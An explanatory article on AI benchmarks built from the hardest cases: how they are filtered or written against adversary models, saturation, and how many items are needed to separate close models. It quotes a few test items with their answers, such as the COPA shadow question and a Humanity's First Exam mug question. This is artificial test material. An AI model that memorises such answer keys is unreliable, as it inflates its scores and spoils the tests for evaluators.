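# Test sets built from the hardest cases: what they show, and why they cannot by themselves rank good and great AI systems

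## What a test set measures and what counts as a hardest case

A test set is a collection of questions or tasks used to measure how well an AI system performs. Developers publish test scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and governments and safety researchers use them to decide which systems need stronger safeguards. For several years, researchers have deliberately built many test sets from cases that the best systems of the day get wrong. These sets are good at exposing faults, but whether they can also distinguish a good system from a very good one depends on what a test score measures.

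### Items, answer keys and chance

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes a task from a benchmark. A task is a skill that a system should show in some format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark is an attempt to measure that skill using a fixed set of passages and questions from one kind of text, and a metric that turns answers into a score. The paper's example is Cosmos, which measures reading comprehension on English personal stories. A system could do well on Cosmos and badly on questions about contracts, and Bowman and Dahl know of no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully.

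An item is a question in a test set together with its correct answer. One item from COPA, a set of handwritten questions about cause and effect, gives the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The answer key, which lists the correct answers, has the sun. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's answer matches the key. COPA's chance level, the accuracy expected from picking at random, is 50% because each item has two options. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 70.6% for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and 100% for people. BERT's score is therefore only 41% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

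The score expected from guessing depends on an exam's format and marking rules. In Vietnam's school-leaving exams, some questions consist of four true/false statements, and a candidate who judges three of the four correctly gets 0.50 points, not 0.75. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, calculated that flipping a coin for every statement earns an average of 0.306 points per question, compared with 0.25 for guessing on a four-option question scored out of 1. Over a whole exam, the expected score from guessing ranges from 19.75% in mathematics, where many answers are free-form, to 27.25% in subjects such as history. A score of 25% could therefore be above or below chance, depending on the subject.

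Accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which items a system failed. Two systems can both score 80% while failing entirely different items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every response to every item, because only those records can reveal a question that is faulty or doesn't separate strong systems from weak ones.

### Three uses of a test set

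A test set can be used to find a system's failures, to rank systems, or to measure a system's absolute level of performance, and each use has different requirements for its items. For example, a hospital considering a model to draft its discharge letters might want a list of the mistakes the model makes, or it might want to know which of two models is better, or whether a model is good enough to use at all.

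A single reproducible mistake is useful to someone looking for failures, even if the letter that caused it is unusual. Ranking two models requires letters that one handles and the other does not, because a letter that both pass or both fail does not change the gap between their scores. To estimate a model's absolute level, meaning how well it does the job regardless of how other models do, the hospital needs letters in roughly the mix that its doctors write.

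A test set can serve one of these uses and fail another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks, along with 1,100 handmade examples of awkward points of grammar, logic and world knowledge, such as double negation. Wang and colleagues offered these extra examples for error analysis, said explicitly that they were not a benchmark, and did not expect scores on them to reflect overall performance. Its successor, SuperGLUE, came with a similar add-on called Winogender, which tests for gender bias by changing only the gender of a pronoun in a sentence and checking whether the system's answer changes. Wang and colleagues explain that a bad result proves a fault, but a good result does not rule one out. For example, a program that gives the same answer to every item gets a perfect parity score with an accuracy of 50%.

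Bowman and Dahl mention in a footnote that, in the extreme case, anyone could build a benchmark entirely from one model's errors. Suppose a model answers 9,800 of 10,000 items correctly. The 200 it missed are very useful for deciding what to fix, but its 0% score on them misrepresents a system that is right 98% of the time. In the slides of a talk based on the paper, Bowman takes a similar view of test items that people write against a live model. He argues that this method does nothing to ensure a valid measure of the task but is a promising way to find problems in a model's behavior.

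The same mark can also correspond to very different ranks. Nguyen and colleagues found from the published results of Vietnam's Economics and Law exam that a mark of 6.00 out of 10 was higher than 8% of candidates' marks in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The format and marking rules stayed the same, but the questions became much harder (1,451 candidates got full marks in 2025, and two did in 2026). A raw mark depends on both the candidate and the questions, so a 6.00 reflected quite different amounts of knowledge in the two years.

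### Hard for people, hard for a model, or costly to get wrong

"The hardest cases" can mean at least three things, and discussions of test sets often slide between them.

Some items are hard for people, such as the 198 four-option questions in graduate-level science that make up GPQA Diamond. Its builders kept a question only if expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. These questions are no longer hard for AI systems. As of September 2026, a Google model led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%.

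Other items are hard for a particular model. One question in Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, which is easy for people to see, but models from several companies got it wrong. The whole benchmark was built from questions of this kind. For each starting question, at least one of five models had to fail at least once in four attempts, and at least three of four human raters had to answer correctly. Such questions soon stop being hard for models. These dated from May to July 2026, and by November the five best models, all newer than the ones used to select the questions, were answering 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try.

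Other cases are rare but cause serious harm when the system gets them wrong. For example, a parent might ask a pharmacy's chatbot how much medicine to give a child, and state the child's weight in pounds when the dosing table uses kilograms. Most adults and any current model could do the conversion, but if the chatbot skips it, the child gets more than twice the right dose. If one message in 10,000 is like this, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of containing one. If the sample does contain one, it counts the same toward accuracy as a question about opening hours.

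Kelly and colleagues compared how hard 19 kinds of question were for people and for models. The two difficulty rankings had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The correlation probably overstates the opposition, because all the questions were originally created to make models fail, and the people and the models answered somewhat different sets of them.

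The Vietnamese exams are free of that problem, because the ministry wrote them for schoolchildren. Across eighteen exams, Nguyen and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.04) between the average human mark and the mark of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Mathematics in 2025 was the hardest exam for the candidates, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen scored a perfect 10. Qwen's marks correlated strongly with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.86). Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a mild link between human and model difficulty. Even so, anyone choosing test items should not assume that those hard for people will be hard for models, or the reverse.

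### Saturation and the turn to harder tests

Researchers went looking for harder items mainly because of saturation, also known as the ceiling effect, in which the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The classic case is GLUE, which scored each system by its average over nine tasks. A system built on ELMo, an early method for representing words in context, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and BERT reached 80.2. By early July 2019, little more than a year after the benchmark appeared, the leading system had 88.4, against an estimate of 87.1 for non-expert people. Although the average score had almost no room left to show improvement, the systems had not mastered English. They reached only 0.42 on the handmade diagnostic examples, on a correlation scale where people reached 0.80.

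Wang and colleagues required every task in SuperGLUE to be difficult. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and invited proposals for new ones. From about 30 proposals, they dropped tasks that BERT already did too well on or that people could not do without extensive training. On the eight tasks that remained, their best version of BERT averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8. They expected the gap to be challenging to close. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight tasks effectively saturated.

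Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give saturation a stricter definition with two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be near the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If only the top models' likeness holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may yet bring it back to life. To put a number on this, they take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divide it by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the size of gap that luck alone would produce), and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

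$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or above, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

The exact count is uncertain. The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so five models that all scored about 40% would also get a high value. It also computes the noise as if a test with n items had only √n, to stop a few very large test sets from dominating the results. With the full n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changes, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation class. For example, the top five models on the Vals AI leaderboard for GPQA Diamond score between 93.94% and 95.45%. The formula gives 0.97 for them with the √n rule and about 0.64 without it.

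In practice, though, GPQA Diamond is no longer useful. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 30.56% on the same questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark does measure its task, many models scoring near the ceiling means that they can do the task. But saturated scores are little help to people who need to compare those models, or to argue that one of them is safe because it lacks some dangerous skill. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere looked for a way around this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They took only items that models had solved, and had another model compare the written solutions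 in pairs. From those comparisons they predicted performance on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But when they repeated this on earlier generations of models in mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

So the usual response is still to build a harder test. Humanity's Last Exam collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and its organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This left more room for the top models' scores to differ. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the spread of scores among the top five models that spring was 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and 26.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

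The room for higher scores may not last long. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. Its main complaint, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was contamination, meaning that test material had leaked into models' training data. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

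Each round of this pushes builders towards a hard-only test set, with the easier items removed or never included. They usually build it by keeping the items that current models fail. Suppose two assistants both do their everyday work well, but one is noticeably better. What can we learn about the difference between them from their scores on a test of only extreme cases?

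## How test sets of hardest cases are built

What a test set of hardest cases shows depends partly on how its builders chose the cases. Some builders take a large pool of questions and delete the easy ones. Others pay people to write questions while a model tries to answer them, invite experts to send in questions and reject those that models get right, or pick the hardest tasks from an existing benchmark. All of these methods rely on an adversary model, a model whose failures determine which items enter the test set. Many builders use more than one such model.

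### Filtering an existing pool

People who write thousands of test questions fall into habits, and a model can learn the habits instead of the task. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, give the example of a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A system has to say what "them" refers to, and it can do so just by matching a positive word to the thing the monkey liked. To remove such items automatically, they introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Adversarial filtering means keeping, from an existing pool, the items that an adversary model gets wrong or cannot easily predict. AFLite works in five steps:

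1. A language model converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The program splits the pool at random and trains a simple classifier on one part to predict the correct answers from those numbers alone. The classifier then predicts the answers for the other part. The program repeats this with many different splits.
3. Each item receives a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions about it that were correct. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
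4. The program removes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed batch size, provided that they reach a threshold such as 0.75.
5. It returns to step 2 with the remaining items. It stops when too few items reach the threshold to fill a batch, or when the pool has shrunk to a minimum size.

For item i, the score is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

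A pool of ten items is small enough to filter by hand. Suppose each item consists of two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. (This is a simplified version of natural language inference, or NLI, a standard task.) The classifier's only input is whether the second sentence contains the word "not". It predicts the more common answer among the training items with the same input, and guesses at random if there is a tie. To keep the arithmetic short, each classifier trains on all but one of the remaining items, instead of on a random part of them. The threshold is 0.75 and the batch size is four.

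| Items | Contains "not"? | Correct answer | Score in first pass | Outcome | Score in second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Yes | Contradicts | 1 | Removed | |
| 3, 4 | Yes | Contradicts | 1 | Kept | About 0.5 |
| 5 | Yes | Follows | 0 | Kept | 0 |
| 6, 7 | No | Follows | 1 | Removed | |
| 8, 9 | No | Follows | 1 | Kept | About 0.5 |
| 10 | No | Contradicts | 0 | Kept | 0 |

When the program holds out item 1, three of the other four items with "not" are contradictions, so the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction. When it holds out item 5, all four of the others are contradictions, so the prediction is wrong. Eight items score 1, but the program can remove only four in one batch. If it removes items 1, 2, 6 and 7, the classifier's prediction about item 3 in the second pass can rest only on item 4, a contradiction, and item 5, which isn't one, so it guesses at random. No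 remaining item reaches 0.75, so the program stops and returns six items.

The four items the filter removed were sound. Item 1 might have paired "The dog is running" with "The dog is not running", which is a fair question with a clear answer. The filter removed it because the word "not" predicted its answer too well.

Sakaguchi and colleagues ran AFLite on a much larger scale. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, and 53,000 passed a check by three other people. The researchers used about 6,000 of these to adapt RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, then used the model to represent the other 47,000 numerically. In each pass they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and removed up to 500 questions. This left 12,282 questions, including 1,767 for the test set. In one of the remaining questions, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.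 No positive or negative word gives the answer away. People scored 94% on the finished benchmark, and the best model of the time scored 79.1%.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied the method to existing datasets. On SNLI, a large collection of NLI items, it cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Little of that drop came from having less training data, because a random cut to about the same size left RoBERTa at 88.3%. Repeating the passes also mattered, since accuracy fell only to 72.1% when the researchers removed the most predictable items all at once with a single model. They also filtered ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. This left more unusual images, such as a butterfly's cocoon, and the best model's accuracy dropped from 84.4% to 63.5%.

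This filtering was meant to make the test harder by removing shortcuts. But human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove some items that are simply easy. An item can get a high predictability score either because it contains a giveaway or because it is straightforward.

The original AFLite filters a whole dataset before it is split into training and test items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter only test items. Their version trains its classifiers only on training items and removes every test item that reaches the threshold, with no limit on how many it removes in one pass. They tried 18 adversary models on four datasets, and in most cases the first pass removed more than half of the test items. The ranking of models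 on the remaining items changed with the choice of adversary.

### Writing questions against a live model

Filtering selects only from existing questions. In model-in-the-loop writing, people write new ones while seeing whether an adversary model fails them, so they can probe for a weakness and adjust what they write.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write sentences that a model would label wrongly, over three rounds. Each worker got a short passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The worker wrote a sentence that fitted the label, then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model's label was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the worker's label, and a third settled any disagreement.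 For example, one passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model labelled it "neither".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger adversary, using the data they had just collected.

| Round | Adversary | Source of passages | Share of written sentences that were verified errors | Test items |
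|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained partly on round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained partly on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and other text | 8.6% | 1,200 |

In the second and third rounds, a program picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The test sets contain only verified errors, so BERT scored 0% on the first one. The RoBERTa models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the test sets from their own rounds, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

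*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to reading comprehension, but with three adversary models side by side. The resulting collection is called AdversarialQA. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model then highlighted its own answer. It won if its F1 score was above 40%, and the worker kept trying until it lost. F1 measures the overlap between the two answers by combining the share of the model's words that are right with the share of the right words it found. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model highlighted "New York City", the score would be 80% and the model would win.

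The three adversaries, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF (an older reading-comprehension model), BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44%. They used each adversary to write a separate set of 10,000 training questions, 1,000 development questions and 1,000 test questions. Bartolo and colleagues dropped a development or test question if none of three other people could find the answer. Even after that check, people did worse on questions written against stronger adversaries, and their average F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF test set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa one.

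Most of the items from both projects were for training models, not testing them. Adversarial NLI has 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items, and its training set includes sentences that the adversary labeled correctly. Researchers also used AFLite to make better training data. A lopsided training set is fine if it improves the model, which researchers can check on other tests, but lopsidedness in a test set directly affects the score.

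The set that Bartolo and colleagues built with BiDAF remained useful for training but was already becoming outdated as a test. Training on it raised RoBERTa's F1 on questions written to defeat RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9, close to the 41.0 reached by training on questions of that kind. On the BiDAF set itself, RoBERTa scored 73.2, not far from the human score of 78.5.

### A test that keeps moving

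Nie and colleagues suggested that people could write a new round against the new models whenever models caught up. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website for this, starting with four tasks: NLI, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote posts to trick a model, the researchers retrained it on those posts, and the analysts tried again, for four rounds.

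Kiela and colleagues argued that the worst case is much more interesting than the average case, because a system in a critical role must handle the worst case. That is a good reason to search for failures, but the results don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

A moving test also makes scores hard to compare over time, as with the Vietnamese exams, because each round has different questions. Kiela and colleagues proposed measuring how often people fool the model, which doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. Nie and colleagues had used the same measure, assuming that the workers stayed equally good and the passages equally hard. Their third round didn't meet that condition because they had added new kinds of text, so the verified error rate rose slightly even though the model was stronger. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

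### Expert questions behind a model filter

Crowdworkers can find a model's weaknesses, but they can't write questions at the edge of current knowledge. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI sought questions from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

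*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how submitted questions were selected for the benchmark. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation of the solution. A program then tested the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were among the leading models of late 2024. If the question had no image, the program also tested it on two more OpenAI models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model answered it incorrectly.

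Phan and colleagues give two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions, which had at least five options. In one, at most one model could answer correctly. In the other, the models together had to do worse than random guessing. A question can meet the first version but not the second. For example, if one of four models answers a five-option question correctly, their combined accuracy is 25%, which is above the 20% expected from guessing.

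The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions proved too hard for the models. In the first stage of human review, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each of these questions and suggested improvements. They looked for questions with a single, precise answer that nobody could find with a simple web search. In the second stage, the organisers and the most careful reviewers chose the best. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the organisers hold others back to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

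The reviews were necessary because a question that models get wrong may not test advanced knowledge, as noted in the review instructions. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so some errors got through and the organisers had to look for them after release.

The organisers also encouraged contributors to change a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for instance by adding answer options. To that extent, these experts were writing questions to defeat live models, as the crowdworkers were.

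GPT-4o and o1, which had been used to screen the questions, still scored 2.7% and 8% on the finished benchmark. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, and Phan and colleagues chose not to remove questions that a model later answered correctly. They warn that small changes in scores this close to zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Hard tasks taken from a larger benchmark

Another approach is to wait for the results of a broad benchmark and keep the parts where models did worst. BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 authors contributed, ranging from logic puzzles to tests for social bias. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 of them. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules that its builders used to exclude the others. They dropped tasks with:

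- more than three subtasks
- fewer than 103 examples
- no scores from human raters
- answers that a program could not mark as multiple choice or by exact match
- a best reported model score above the average human rater's.

Only the last rule concerns difficulty. The builders could exclude a task that was extremely hard for models because it was too small or too awkward to mark. They then took up to 250 questions from each remaining task, 6,511 in total, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Because they chose whole tasks rather than single questions, the test set could include many easy questions from tasks that were hard on average.

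The difficulty of the tasks also depended on the prompt. The models had fallen short of the human average when asked for an answer directly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on the same tasks. It did better on average when the prompt included three worked examples with their reasoning, and nearly as well when the researchers filled that reasoning with logical errors.

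By early 2025 the newest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports other weaknesses. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and some tasks had shortcuts. In a task to identify shapes from drawing commands, the answer was always a triangle when there were three commands of a certain type.

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard by replacing each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill, rather than by selecting from the existing questions. They tried each new task on two Google models, one general-purpose and one specialized in reasoning, and kept changing it until both scored below 70%.

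One of the old tasks was to work out whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Making the expressions longer had almost no effect, because the model solved them with a line of Python. So the researchers replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

Kazemi and colleagues admit that this ties the benchmark to their two models. If neither had used code, the researchers might have stopped at the longer expressions, which would have been too easy for any model that used it. They also say that comparing the two models with others may be unfair until newer versions come out. But most of the tasks were also hard for OpenAI's o3-mini, which played no part in the design and scored above 70% on only four of the 23.

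### Whose failures decide

| Test set | What the builders select | Whose failures count | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Single questions | Simple classifiers that use one model's representation | Whether the answer is clear, before filtering |
| Adversarial NLI | Single questions | One model in round 1, a group of similar models later | Whether the label is right |
| AdversarialQA | Single questions | One model for each set | Whether someone else can find the answer |
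| Humanity's Last Exam | Single questions | Four to six models from three companies | Whether the question is precise and demanding enough |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Whole tasks | The best reported model | The answers of human raters set the bar |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Whole tasks | Two models from one company | Which skills each task should test |

When a single model is used to select questions for a test set, some get in by chance. Bartolo and colleagues took each model they had used to select questions and retrained it on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On the test set written against BERT, the original model matched none of the answers exactly, but the retrained versions matched 18.9% on average. So nearly a fifth of the questions were hard for the original copy of BERT but not for BERT in general.

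AFLite selects hard items less directly. It keeps items whose answers simple classifiers can't reliably predict from a model's representations, but it never checks whether the full model fails on them. The full model may still answer them correctly, as RoBERTa did for 62.6% of the SNLI items that survived a filter based on its own representations.

Requiring several models to fail removes many but not all of the questions that a single model would fail by chance. Suppose each of six models has a 20% chance of answering a certain question correctly, and their results are independent. All six will fail it about 26% of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$), and it will enter the benchmark as a question that no model could answer. Models built in similar ways also tend to share weaknesses, so six failures may be weaker evidence that a question is hard than six independent failures would be. For that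 reason, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures as adversaries when they began a fourth round of Adversarial NLI.

Most of these test sets use human judgment only to confirm that the answers are right. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could also reject a question they found uninteresting, even if every model had answered it wrong. BIG-Bench Hard used human scores as the standard of comparison and kept only tasks on which people did at least as well as the best model. It could therefore include a task on which people averaged 95% and the best model 90%, even though the task was easy for both, but had to exclude one on which people averaged 40% and the best model 45%.

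## What hard cases reveal that ordinary ones hide

Test builders look for hard cases because two good systems give the same answers to most ordinary questions. A test of ordinary questions can therefore need a huge number of them to detect a small difference, and it may never include the one case where a model makes a dangerous or absurd mistake.

### How many items a small difference takes

Every score depends partly on luck, because a different sample of items would have given a slightly different score. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the common standard of 80% power, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when two models are equally good.

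Suppose each of two models takes its own random sample of n items, and their true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$. To meet that standard, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket measures the noise that each item contributes. It shrinks as the models approach 100%, because a model that nearly always succeeds leaves little to luck.

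| True accuracies | Noise (square bracket) | Difference squared | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | 0.3139 | 0.0001 | About 24,600 |
| 98% and 98.1% | 0.0382 | 0.000001 | About 300,000 |

Bowman and Dahl compare the same two improvements, each of which removes 5% of the remaining errors. They write that detecting the second takes about 100 times as much data, but this calculation gives a factor of about 12. The difference in accuracy is ten times smaller, which alone would require 100 times as many items. However, the noise is also about eight times smaller, which cancels most of that increase.

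In practice both models usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison sharper. The standard method for this, McNemar's test, uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of the test, the number of items needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a model with 80% accuracy from one with 81% takes about 3,900 test items if the two disagree on 5% of them, which fits Bowman and Dahl's estimate of a few thousand. If disagreements fall in proportion to errors, models at 98% and 98.1% disagree on 0.5% of items, and distinguishing them takes about 39,000 items, ten times as many. It would take 100 times as many only if the better models disagreed as often as the weaker ones.

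Card and colleagues' estimates for GLUE suggest that better models disagree with each other less. On one task with 9,796 items, where the best model scored 91.6%, a new model had to be 0.67 percentage points better to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. On another task, where the best model scored 97.5%, a gain of 0.55 points was enough, even though there were only 5,463 items.

Using only hard items can make a test set ten times smaller without changing its verdict. Suppose the models at 98% and 98.1% both get the same nine-tenths of the items right every time. All their errors are in the remaining tenth, where they score 80% and 81%. McNemar's test ignores items that both models get right, so a tester could delete the easy nine-tenths and reach the same verdict with 3,900 items instead of 39,000. This works only if the tester knows in advance which items are easy, without using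 either model's failures to identify them. Items that both models fail don't help distinguish them either.

Many published comparisons have used too few items. Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE and estimated that only 46% came from comparisons with adequate power. On MRPC, a GLUE task with 1,725 test items, the claimed improvements averaged 0.63 points, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of 1.62 points or more. A significant difference on a test this small tends to be an overestimate, because only an unusually large measured gap reaches significance.

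Leaderboards of newer models have the same problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers five small open models on four tasks, including WinoGrande. Seven pairs of scores were within two percentage points of each other. Six of these differences were not significant on any of four statistical tests. For the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05.

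Small differences between models can sometimes be detected without harder questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the gap needed for a statistically significant result at about 11 percentage points if the analysis ignores that both models were given the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each, can make the necessary gap much smaller. Averaging helps because the randomness in a model's own answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. But it can't reveal a difference on a question that both models always get right.

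### Points a model can earn without reading the question

A model can get an ordinary item right for the wrong reason. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for such items in MMLU, a collection of 14,042 four-option questions on subjects from abstract algebra to marketing. They showed seven leading open models only the answer options. For example, a model might see "Iron", "Hydrogen", "Methane" and "Helium" without the question, which asks for the second most common element in the solar system. All seven picked the correct option with more than 80% confidence on 4.37% of the items.

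The best of these models, Qwen2-72B, scored 84.1% on the full test. If it also got these items right when it could see the questions, they account for more than four points of its score, and removing them would lower the score to 83.4%. The ranking of the seven models would hardly change, since all of them could answer these items without seeing the questions, but each model's score would be a slightly more accurate measure of its absolute level.

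The 4.37% may be an underestimate, because an item stays in the test if even one of the seven models fails to guess its answer. Gupta and colleagues treat correct answers given without seeing the question as a sign of contamination. They could also come from a pattern in how people write correct and incorrect options, and in either case the model doesn't need to understand the question.

The effect can be much larger when a filter targets many cues at once. RoBERTa dropped 30 points on SNLI after AFLite filtering, though the filter probably also removed some items that were simply easy. Bowman and Dahl accept that such filtering can remove trivial giveaways, but they object that it doesn't guarantee a valid test of the remaining skill and can also remove items that test skills the adversary model has already mastered.

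Writers can also build an item so that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Humanity's First Exam includes well-known riddles with an important detail changed. A model that remembers the solution and one that works it out give the same answer to the original riddle but different answers to the altered one. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8% of the wrong answers on that benchmark, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

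### Room for better models to score higher

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, advises benchmark designers to keep current performance low by concentrating on what is hardest for current systems and removing what those systems have already solved. The reason is mostly to motivate researchers, who will assume that little of the problem is left if models already score 90%.

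Hendrycks and Woodside want a test's designers to show that a better method can already make some progress on it, and to include enough items to detect a 1% improvement. They don't recommend making the test as hard as possible. They also warn against updating a benchmark often, because that makes scores hard to compare over time. A designer who follows all this advice has to start with a test that leaves room for scores to improve for years.

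Gupta and colleagues tried to create new room in old tests. Their method, SMART filtering, removes three kinds of items:

- easy items, which all seven models answer correctly with more than 80% confidence
- items that all seven can answer from the options alone
- near-duplicates, of which it randomly removes half from each group of similar items.

The filter keeps a random tenth of the easy items so testers can notice if a future model loses a basic skill. The researchers applied it to MMLU and two smaller multiple-choice tests, ARC (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering.

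| Test set | Items before | Items after | Best score before | Best score after | Agreement of rankings (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 93.9% | 83.0% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 88.5% | 84.5% | 0.965 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 29 models form 406 pairs, and a τ of 0.951 means only about 10 pairs changed order. So the ranking barely changed, even though the filter removed more than two-thirds of ARC.

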